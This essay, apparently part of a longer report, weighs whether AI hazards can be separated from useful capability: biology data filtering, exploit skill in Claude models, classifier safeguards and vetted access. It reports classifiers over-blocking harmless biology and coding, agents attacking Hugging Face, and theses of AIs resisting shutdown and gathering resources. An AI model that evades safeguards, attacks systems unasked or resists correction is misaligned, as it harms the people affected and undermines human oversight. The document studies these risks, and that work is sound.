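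The removed field includes the development of vaccines and antiviral drugs. A random sample of 100 terms from the O'Brien word list includes "inactivated vaccine", "memory B cells" and elvitegravir, a drug for HIV. The strict filter removes any document with two terms from the list. Under the milder filter, the classifier can keep some of these documents, but it is designed to recognise a document's subject, and vaccine and drug research often has the same subject as the dangerous material.

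The protein experiments show the difficulty most clearly. A vaccine designer may want to know which mutations a viral protein can tolerate, because the virus could use them to escape the immune system. Someone trying to make the virus more harmful would want the same information. Maiwald and colleagues measure success by how much less accurately a model predicts which mutations are tolerated, but that loss of accuracy also makes the model less useful to the vaccine designer, so the hazard of this particular ability is inseparable from its benefit.

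Filtering out only a few virus families would preserve most of a model's knowledge of virology, since the effect is largely limited to the excluded families. But the most dangerous viruses are also the ones for which the world most needs vaccines, so even a narrow filter could remove knowledge useful for vaccine development.

A model without dangerous biological knowledge is also bad at telling dangerous questions from harmless ones. Models that Rathi and Radford trained without medical tokens could recognise medical questions and learn to refuse them, but struggled to distinguish neurology from infectious disease. Lee and colleagues found that models that retained more of their hazardous knowledge refused more selectively, although the correlation was moderate (0.54). Removing the knowledge therefore makes a model less able to refuse only the dangerous requests.

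Most customers, such as lawyers and programmers, lose nothing when a model has never read about viral genetics, so for them the hazard is close to a separable by-product. Virologists can keep the benefit only if they get the missing knowledge through an unfiltered model, an added module or a private library. The hazard then remains wherever that knowledge is kept, much as uranium enrichment remains dangerous in the country that supplies everyone else's reactor fuel. No one has measured how much a lack of such access would set back vaccine research, or how much it would cost to vet the people who need it.

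### Larger models and real hazards

The largest filtered model in these studies has 6.9 billion parameters, and O'Brien and colleagues stopped training it once the unfiltered version could answer half of the WMDP-Bio questions. It was weaker than other open models of its size, and weaker still than the leading commercial models. Rathi and Radford write that most leading developers do some filtering, but O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none of these developers had explained precisely what they removed or how they checked the result.

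Several of the studies found that filtering becomes more effective as models grow, meaning that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens. The filtered protein models still got better at viral predictions as they grew, only more slowly. The widening gap is encouraging, but safety depends on how much a model can actually do, and a very large filtered model might contain more knowledge of a hazard than a small unfiltered one.

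The trend could also reverse. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through a filter, or from a handful that a user supplies. It might also infer missing facts from the chemistry and biology it was allowed to learn, a possibility none of these experiments tested. Labelling also becomes harder. Rathi and Radford used models far more capable than the ones they were training to decide what counted as medical, but the developer of the world's most capable model has no stronger model to use for this task.

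Medical knowledge may also be easier to filter out than dangerous biological knowledge. Medicine is a large field with its own vocabulary, so a classifier can find most of it. Knowledge that would help someone make a weapon is a small part of virology and microbiology, and it is written in the same words as the harmless work around it. A narrow filter will miss some of it, and widening the filter will remove more of the surrounding science.

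## Hacking skill in general-purpose coding models

A developer can leave viral genetics out of a model's training because most customers never ask about it. Programming is harder to leave out because many customers pay for help with it, and a programmer who can spot errors in code can also spot ways for an attacker to get in. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic released a series of models that were all good at coding but differed in hacking skill. It had tried to limit that skill in some of them, so the releases are a rough natural experiment on whether coding and hacking skills can be separated.

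### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets someone do what its designers meant to prevent. One in the operating system FreeBSD went unnoticed for 17 years. The code had room for 96 bytes of an incoming message but checked only that the message was under 400 bytes, so a long message could overwrite neighbouring memory. A programmer who notices this mistake can fix it by correcting the length check.

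An attacker who notices a bug like this still has most of the work to do. A message that is too long will usually just crash the program. To turn the bug into an exploit that takes over the machine, the attacker has to make the spilled data do something useful and get past the system's defences. As Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, triggering a bug doesn't prove that an attacker could use it to cause harm.

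Attackers need to find flaws and exploit them, whereas defenders need to find flaws to fix them but can often manage without exploiting them. A model that was good at finding flaws but bad at exploiting them would therefore be close to a clean substitute, as low-carbon energy is for fossil fuels.

Exploits have some use in defence. Anthropic's researchers might have dismissed the FreeBSD flaw as harmless, because a standard protection normally stops such attacks. It took a working exploit, written by the AI model Claude Mythos Preview, to show them that the protection was missing. A working exploit also proves that a reported flaw is real, which saves time for whoever has to fix it.

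### The jump in April 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. A month earlier, the company had described its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, as much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Opus 4.6 had found a number of flaws in Firefox but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times at the same task. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way into a system overnight and had a complete exploit by morning.

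The Firefox test was easier than a real attack because it left out some of the browser's defences. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview adds that nearly all the successes used the same two flaws. But the model also did far better than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, on ExploitGym, a broader test of 898 real flaws that developers have since fixed. Given two hours per flaw, Mythos Preview exploited 157, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6.

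Carlini and colleagues write that they did not explicitly train the model to hack. They say the skill emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, which also made the model better at fixing flaws. The model's own developers are thus directly claiming that its hacking skill is entangled with its general abilities. Anthropic gave this skill as the main reason for not releasing the model to the public. Instead, it gave access to selected organisations that maintain important software, through Project Glasswing.

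Outside tests matter because a company's claim that its product is too dangerous to sell also works as advertising. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes tests by the AI Security Institute, a British government body. The model succeeded 73% of the time at expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It also attempted a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no staff defending it and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform against well-defended targets.

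The research group Epoch AI separated the two skills. Its *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview is about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and even the low end of that range is a clear jump.

The evidence on finding flaws is much less clear. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free usage, and a more intensive search with any good model would find more flaws. Mythos Preview found only one flaw, a minor one, in curl, a widely used program for transferring data whose maintainers had already checked the code with other AI tools. AISLE, a security start-up, says that even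 some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, flatly denies that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding flaws.

Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview was better at it mainly because it raised fewer false alarms and judged better which flaws mattered. If that is right, ordinary coding models could find flaws before 2026, and the ability to exploit them came later, in a more capable model.

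### Two attempts to hold the skill back

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. During training, Anthropic had experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's hacking abilities, that is, to lower them without lowering its other abilities. Bathgate, in *‘We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities’*, could not remember another developer trying to weaken one of its own leading models.

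The attempt may have had some effect. CyberGym tests whether a model can write an input that triggers a known flaw, given a description of the flaw. The personal blog jcmunera reports scores of 73.1% for Opus 4.7 and 83.1% for Mythos Preview. Epoch AI uses a revised score of 74% for Opus 4.6, so Opus 4.7 was no better than its predecessor on CyberGym, though it was noticeably better at software engineering. A successful selective reduction would produce this pattern, but this is one score on one test. In another test, models tried to steal from smart contracts, which are programs that hold cryptocurrency. Cheng and colleagues report that only Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview could break into one of the twelve contracts.

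Anthropic took a simpler approach with its next two Opus models. According to its *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic deliberately avoided training either Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 on hacking tasks. When Opus 5 came out on 24 July 2026, Anthropic also had Mythos 5, a modest improvement on Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 compares the three models with their safeguards switched off.

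| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where it took full control | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: working exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench: simulated attacks completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

OSS-Fuzz tests whether a model can both find flaws and exploit them, while the Firefox and ExploitBench tests start from known flaws that the model only has to exploit. In OSS-Fuzz, the model gets about 830 places where open-source programs take in outside data, with no hint about what might be wrong. It has to find a flaw at each one and exploit it as far as possible, from a crash up to full control of the program. Opus 5 found flaws at almost as many targets as Mythos 5 but took full control less than a third as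 often.

These scores allow a rough version of the test that holds the benefit fixed, because Opus 5 is about as good at programming as Mythos 5. On one coding test, Opus 5 came within 0.5% of the best score of Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic sells to the public with safeguards. On another, it beat every other model. Opus 5 had 99% of Mythos 5's success at finding flaws and 31% to 75% of its success on the four measures of attack. If the choice of training caused the whole difference, the entangled share, φ, would be close to 1 for finding flaws and at most 0.31 to 0.75 for exploiting them, depending on the measure. A better method might push these figures lower.

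### How much the comparison can show

The training choice may not have caused the whole difference, or even most of it. Opus 5 costs half as much to use as Fable 5, which suggests it is a smaller model, and a larger model might be better at exploits regardless of its training. It is also unclear whether Mythos 5 had any training that Opus 5 lacked. Carlini and colleagues write that they did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to hack either. Its training tasks could still have included some security exercises, but if they did not, leaving such exercises out of Opus 5's training cannot explain why Opus 5 did worse.

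In the Firefox test, Opus 5 made at least some progress in 87% of attempts, close to Mythos 5's 90%, but finished far fewer exploits. On ExploitGym, it was close to Mythos 5 when both had two hours but fell behind when they had six, according to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*. Opus 5 therefore seems to struggle in the later stages of an exploit. It might lack specialist practice or just be worse at very long tasks, and the scores don't settle which.

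The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is cleaner, because Anthropic avoided hacking tasks in training both. Opus 4.8 produced 2 complete exploits on ExploitBench and Opus 5 produced 99. On Firefox, the success rate rose from 9% to 52%. Anthropic attributes the improvement to general gains in capability. So even if leaving out hacking tasks makes a model worse at exploitation, the next model may regain most of the lost skill. The omission may therefore delay this skill in a developer's models by about a generation, which is useful if defenders use the time well.

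The result for finding flaws also needs some caution, because the OSS-Fuzz test used only places where a crash was known to be possible. Two models that both score about 80% may have found nearly everything practical to find, and a harder test might show a gap between them. The best models had already nearly mastered every public test of discovery that Epoch AI could find.

There is good reason to expect skill at coding and skill at finding flaws to go together. Someone debugging a program and someone looking for a way into it both read the code and ask what will happen if the input is longer than expected or arrives in the wrong order. It is hard to see what a developer could leave out of training to prevent a model from finding ways in without making it worse at debugging. Exploiting a flaw takes some knowledge that most programmers never need, such as how to defeat a browser's memory protections,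 but the rest is planning, writing code and trying again after a failure, which customers want models to do.

A proper experiment would train the same model twice, once with security tasks and once without, and compare the two versions on coding and hacking. None of these releases included such an experiment. The evidence fits the view that finding flaws is hard to separate from coding, but it only loosely fits the view that exploiting them is partly separable.

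Lower skill at exploitation may also improve safety less than one would expect from the scores. The AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 5 and judged it about as capable as Mythos 5 of attacking small company networks with weak security. It completed the 32-step attack in 8 of 10 attempts. On a harder network with basic protections, it reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any earlier model, though it completed fewer steps on average than the Mythos models. The institute builds these networks with common weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords, and an intruder who finds a reused password does not need a sophisticated exploit.

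### Attack and defence

If developers can't remove a model's ability to find flaws, the harm depends largely on whether attackers or defenders gain more from it. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more in the long run, and give the example of fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until something breaks. When fuzzers first came into wide use, people worried that they would help attackers, which they did, but they are now a standard tool for defence.

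A company can search its own code for flaws before selling it, and one fix protects every customer who installs it. These are real advantages for defenders, but attackers need only one way in. Attackers can also learn from published fixes, which show where the flaws were, and many users take weeks or months to install them. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known flaws in the Linux operating system. It picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. By speeding up attackers, AI gives users less time to install a fix before someone can exploit the flaw.

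Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start, and in its first weeks Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. Security experts checked 1,752 of the flaws that the project's model rated serious. About 91% were real, and 62% were both real and serious.

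Repairs went much more slowly. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects and knew of fixes for 97, according to a notice from its public dashboard quoted in Openwall (2026). Many of the reports were recent, and maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

Nearly five months after the project began, fewer than 2% of the 26,153 suspected flaws had been fixed. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger. Anthropic's dashboard gave 421, and Garrity could not reconcile the two figures. Only about a tenth of the suspected flaws had reached the ledger, because people have to check each one first. The model also tended to overstate how serious flaws were. Of the flaws that both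 the model and the maintainers had rated, the model rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%.

Companies that repair their own code have done better. Customers of an Anthropic security tool used Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. So AI can speed up fixing flaws as well as finding them, at least where the code's owner has staff to check the result.

Finding the unfixed flaws did not in itself make software less safe, because they already existed. They become more dangerous once attackers can run the same search, which is cheap. A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost Anthropic less than $20,000 and found several dozen problems. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to be widely available within 6 to 12 months. The head start was therefore useful, but probably too short for most open-source projects.

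Defenders could also use formal verification, which means proving that a program has no flaws of a certain kind, rather than fixing flaws one at a time. This has traditionally been extremely slow. Proving that the core of seL4, a small operating system, is correct took about 20 person-years. AI models that are good at coding could speed up the work by writing the proofs. A computer can check every step, so nobody has to trust the model.

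A proof of this kind helps defenders far more than attackers, because it rules out flaws that nobody has found yet. But it covers only the property that was proved. For example, a proof that a program cannot crash with a memory error would not reveal a login page that lets in the wrong people. Someone would also have to write down exactly who should get in and prove that the page follows that rule.

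Proofs and repairs reduce the danger without making any model less capable. Mythos Preview found several flaws in Linux that an attacker could trigger from another computer, but after thousands of attempts it could not exploit any of them remotely, because Linux has several layers of defence. The skill of finding flaws may therefore be almost inseparable from coding while much of the harm it could do is separable, though separating it would require rebuilding a great deal of software. Many routers, hospital machines and factory controllers run software that nobody updates, so fixes never reach them, and replacing this old equipment will take years, as it will with power stations.

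## One AI model sold with and without safeguards

Nobody has yet trained a model that programs as well as the best ones but can't hack. A company that keeps its model on its own computers can instead leave the hacking skill in the model and control who can use it. Pharmacists similarly control access to morphine by keeping it behind the counter, though the drug is still addictive.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has sold the same model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5, which has safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Claude Mythos 5 has some of those safeguards lifted, and only approved organisations can use it. Versions 5.1 and 5.2 keep this arrangement. Because the two products have the same capabilities, any difference in what their customers can do comes from the safeguards.

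### Classifiers, fallback and the safety margin

A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. According to Anthropic, Fable 5's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). When a classifier blocks a request or answer, the request normally goes to a weaker model, which at launch was Claude Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice.

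The choice of fallback model affects both how much danger remains and how useful the answers are to harmless users. Anthropic found that Fable 5 with its classifiers on was about as good at hacking tasks as Opus 4.8. In the Firefox test described earlier, Opus 4.8 produced about a tenth as many working exploits as Mythos 5, so on that measure the fallback removes about 90% of the danger. A lawyer whose question accidentally triggers a classifier still gets an answer from a good model. Anthropic later made the newer Opus 5 the fallback for biology but kept Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, presumably because Opus 5 is much better at writing exploits.

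A classifier can miss a dangerous request or block a harmless one (a false positive). The developer can reduce one kind of mistake by accepting more of the other. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, a zone it calls the safety margin. A request has to look clearly safe to get through, and someone who gets slightly past the classifier usually reaches only harmless material. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model so that it could release the model's other abilities widely.

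The main drawback of reducing harm this way is false positives, which give Fable's customers weaker answers. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding by AI agents. Some of that gap may be chance, but the underlying model is the same, and Anthropic acknowledges that the safeguards probably lowered Fable's scores. The older Fable 5 scored 42.0%, well below the 52.3% of Opus 5, a cheaper model.

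### False positives since June

At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards fired in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes requests that the classifiers were right to stop, so it is not a false-positive rate. It also averages over all customers, while the blocks fell mostly on a few subjects. The company had chosen to block nearly all biology. If 2% of sessions were about biology and every one set off a classifier, the average could still be under 5%, even though biologists could hardly use the model.

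Users soon complained about the safeguards, and *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes harmless requests that stopped sessions in the middle of a task. In every outside evaluation covered by *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the classifiers also made Fable 5 refuse some test questions or pass them to Opus 4.8, so the scores partly reflected the weaker model.

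thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Anthropic's plan for a hidden safeguard that would make Fable 5 less effective at helping people develop leading AI models, without telling them or switching them to another model. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, and later reversed the policy. A hidden safeguard makes false positives hard to correct because users who get a poor answer don't know they have anything to report.

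On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government put export controls on both models. The controls required Anthropic to block foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. According to Anthropic, the government had learned that Amazon researchers could get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

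Anthropic tested other models and found that many weaker ones could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. If Anthropic's account is right, the classifier interrupted programmers more often and added very little safety, since an attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. However, Anthropic had an interest in describing the problem as minor.

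Since then, the company has reported large reductions in blocking, but the figures count different things.

| Date in 2026 | Reported figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| June | Under 5% | Sessions in which any of Fable 5's classifiers fired |
| August | 85% fewer | Biology fallbacks in Fable 5, compared with launch |
| September | 60% fewer | Cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, Fable 5.1 compared with Fable 5 |
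| November | 55% fewer | All blocks in early testing, Fable 5.2 compared with Fable 5.1 |

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the August figure as a cut of about 85% in biology-related fallbacks across the company's products. A few weeks later, Anthropic described it more narrowly, as a cut in how often the safeguards fire on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. If the narrower description is right, biology-related fallbacks as a whole could have fallen by less. Either way, the figure covers only Fable 5's biology classifier, not Fable's cybersecurity classifier or the cybersecurity classifiers on Opus 5, which Anthropic says fire less readily than Fable's.

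The September figure of 60% reflects both better classifiers and a change in the rules. Fable 5.1 may search source code for vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 could not, so requests that used to be blocked now go through. The classifiers still stop it from writing exploits, breaking into systems to test their security, or looking for flaws in compiled programs. Drawing the line there makes sense if many models can find flaws but fewer can exploit them, as the evidence on Mythos Preview suggested. But the part of the 60% that comes from the rule change doesn't show that Anthropic has become better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones.

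The November figure is the best evidence of that. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%, and that Anthropic considers the safeguards as robust as before. If these were the only two kinds of block, a total fall of 55% implies that cybersecurity had accounted for about three-quarters of them. If the safeguards are equally robust, customers now get the same protection with less than half as many blocks, after about ten weeks of improvement. The cost of solar power took most of a decade to fall by a comparable proportion. Some of the early gains were probably easy, though, because Anthropic had started with classifiers it knew to be too broad.

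### Requests that look alike

Professional biology remains largely restricted despite better classifiers. In August, Anthropic still sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, and said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. According to Pogorelec, Fable 5.2 still blocked most biology research. Turner (2026), in *Do something interesting with Fable 5.2*, was impressed by the model but warned that anyone doing real biological work would probably run into a safeguard.

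A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a classifier sorts requests into kinds. For each kind, let *q* be the share that comes from people who mean harm. Let *H* be the extra harm such a person could do with Fable's answer instead of the weaker model's, and *B* the extra value of Fable's answer to a harmless user. Blocking that kind of request is worthwhile when

qH > (1 − q)B.

If *H* is a million times *B*, the developer should block any kind of request when more than about one in a million comes from someone who means harm. Nearly everyone it blocks will then mean no harm, even if the classifier sorts every request into the right kind.

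Training helps a classifier sort requests more finely. For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the rules on which subjects are allowed, asked experts to comment on them and retrained the classifier. It could then distinguish a question about a blood test, where *q* is practically zero, from one about growing a virus. But a classifier that reads only the words of a request can't distinguish a vaccine researcher from an attacker who types the same words.

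Anthropic gives two examples of research that looks dangerous. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. An attacker could describe a weapons project in much the same terms, and Anthropic believes that sophisticated attackers know how to do so.

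A more capable model increases both the harm that safeguards can prevent and the benefit they can block. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a step in designing harmless viruses that carry gene therapies into cells. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 beat specialised protein models without explicit training for the task, and warns that the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus. Mythos 5.1 can also design proteins that attach to a chosen target in the body, which is how many drugs work. Nearly half of its designs across 12 targets worked, compared with the 10 to 15% that Anthropic gives as typical. For this work, a drug company using Fable is limited to what an Opus model can do. The loss is smaller than those two percentages suggest, because Opus models can design proteins too, but it affects the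 work that Anthropic considers AI's greatest opportunity to do good.

### Checking who is asking

When two requests are identical, the developer can still check who sent them. Vetting lowers *q*, because a smaller share of approved virologists than of the general public will be planning an attack. Anthropic now has a Life Sciences Verification Program and a Cyber Verification Program, which give approved customers access to Mythos with looser safeguards for their own field. Anthropic keeps the other safeguards in place, so an approved biologist doesn't also get help with hacking.

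Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the three levels of the company's cybersecurity programme. The lowest, Defense Access, covers work such as analysing malicious software and checking whether a reported flaw is real. Individuals can apply with a passport or other photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. The next level allows customers to write exploits and stage authorised break-ins. It is only for organisations, with up to 75 users each. The highest is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank payments, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Every level forbids activities such as extortion and the mass destruction of data.

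Anthropic aims to answer Defense Access applications in two days and second-level applications in two weeks, although high demand has slowed the second-level ones. The longer delay came before most people could apply. At first only Project Glasswing's partners had Mythos Preview, and the company added about 150 organisations in June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In August, the verification programme still covered only the weaker Opus and Sonnet models, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced the extension to Mythos on 6 October, six months after Mythos Preview. OpenAI took a more open approach in April, planning to give thousands of verified individuals access to its cybersecurity tools, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens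 powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

Biologists have also had to wait for access. On 27 August, Anthropic had only just enrolled its first life sciences participants, and everyone else working in biology and chemistry was still limited to Opus models. At release, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations. By November, biomedical research organisations could apply for access, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

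Vetting favours people with credentials. A small security-testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old and at least two testers with professional certificates. A talented newcomer who works alone can't get beyond Defense Access. These rules are a reasonable way to lower *q*, but they exclude many people who would have done no harm, and credentials don't guarantee good intentions. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the 2001 anthrax letters, and he would probably have passed most such checks.

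The safeguards also reduce users' privacy. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that the company keeps requests to all Fable and Mythos models, and the models' answers, for at least 30 days by default, because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that some outside testers of Fable 5 held back their private test questions because of this retention. Anthropic is introducing a system that would let business customers keep the records on storage they control, and has exempted some of them from retention in the meantime. The loss of privacy may therefore be partly avoidable.

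Customers can also benefit from Mythos through a finished service. Businesses outside the verification programme can use Claude Security, in which Mythos 5.2 scans their code for flaws and tracks whether they have fixed them. This is safer than giving them direct access to the model, but they can do fewer things with it.

### How long the separation lasts

Users can sometimes get past a classifier by wording a request in an unusual way, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to this.

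Open-weight models are a bigger problem for this approach. They run without any classifier or identity check, so the protection lasts only until an open-weight model has the same ability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores to estimate that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. For hacking, Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind.

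On these estimates, restricting access to a new ability gives defenders a head start of between three and seven months. The longer estimate, six to seven months, is more relevant to Mythos because it is for hacking. Mythos Preview was announced on 7 April, so that head start would end between early October and early November. Most security workers outside Project Glasswing could first apply for a Mythos model on 6 October, so many of them may have got it at about the time that attackers could download something similar. They had some defences before then, since approved customers had Opus models with looser safeguards and Fable 5.1 could already search for flaws. But a slow vetting process can use up most of the head start that restricted access gives defenders.

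The lag starts again for each new model's new capabilities, so a developer that stays ahead can always restrict access to its newest ones. Older capabilities keep becoming available without those restrictions. Anthropic's safeguards against distillation are partly meant to slow this, since a rival could shorten the lag by training on Fable's answers. Neither estimate of the lag measures knowledge of biology, where it could be longer or shorter. If the developers of open-weight models filtered virology out of their training data, restrictions on biology might remain effective for longer, at least until someone retrained those models on the missing material.

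Safeguards on customers' access also don't restrict how the company itself uses the model. Anthropic reports that its own protein designers used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, while Fable sent most of the public's biology questions to a weaker model. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) describes an unreleased research model that made more than 30 biological models run about four times as fast on average. The company has also set up a biology laboratory, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026). This work may well lead to useful medicines, but outsiders have to rely on the company's own controls to keep it safe, and the developer always has its most capable models before anyone else does.

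## Misaligned goals in capable agents

Classifiers and identity checks guard against customers who want to do harm, but they do little to stop an AI agent from doing harm nobody asked for. In July 2026, OpenAI gave many agents hacking exercises to solve on its own machines. Hundreds of the agents then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This is a case of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend.

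The fault in a misaligned agent may lie partly in its abilities, including the persistence that makes it useful. If the fault is only in its goals, developers could correct those and keep the abilities, much as a power company can change its energy source and still supply electricity.

### The orthogonality thesis

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) states a principle that seems to support the hopeful view: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. As with the two axes of a graph, an agent's position on one implies nothing about its position on the other. An agent of almost any intelligence could therefore, in principle, have almost any final goal, even counting the grains of sand on a beach.

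Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allows exceptions to his orthogonality thesis: a very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong later defended a narrower version of the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*.

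If goals and intelligence vary independently, then for any capable agent with a harmful goal there could be an equally capable one with a harmless goal. A developer who built the harmless agent instead would remove the danger without losing capability, so the entangled share, φ, would be zero.

However, the thesis is only a claim about which agents are possible. Bostrom notes that it does not imply that giving a superintelligent agent a goal that respects human beings is easy. He thinks an agent that cares only about the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one that values human welfare. Similarly, an engineer can know that carbon-free electricity is possible without knowing how to make a solar panel.

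### Instrumental convergence

An agent with a harmless-sounding goal could still be dangerous. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves and gather resources unless their designers took steps to prevent it. Bostrom's version, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that some intermediate aims help with a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His examples are surviving, keeping their current goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources.

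Suppose an agent's only goal is to keep an online shop running. It can't do that if someone switches it off or gives it a different goal, and extra computers would help it handle a rush of orders. The agent therefore has a reason to resist shutdown and acquire computers, even if it doesn't value its own survival.

A modest goal may not solve the problem. Bostrom imagines an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can never be quite certain that it counted correctly, so it could keep gathering resources to check again, as long as checking doesn't require giving up anything it values.

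Bostrom notes some exceptions to his argument. An agent may gain little from extra resources if it lacks the technology to use them efficiently or faces rivals as powerful as itself. It may also change its own goals if that persuades others to trust it. Today's agents, which run on other people's computers, are probably closer to these exceptions than to the all-powerful agent in his main example. Their good behaviour may therefore be weak evidence about later behaviour. An agent with the wrong goal might cooperate while that serves its goal and stop when it has a better option.

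### Goal error multiplied by capability

On this view, harm depends on how wrong an agent's goals are and on how much it can do about them. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them:

expected harm = chance of a harmful goal × damage the agent could do.

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of pursuing a harmful goal and could then do 100 units of damage. The expected harm is 1 unit. If its capability doubles, so that it could do 200 units of damage, the chance has to fall to 0.5% to keep the expected harm at 1. Each further doubling requires the chance to halve again, so after ten doublings it has to be about one in 100,000.

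The same formula gives φ. If the best available training can reduce the chance from 1% to 0.2%, developers can remove 80% of the harm without reducing capability. The remaining 20% falls only if capability falls, so φ is 0.2. A fivefold increase in capability would then return the expected harm to its original level.

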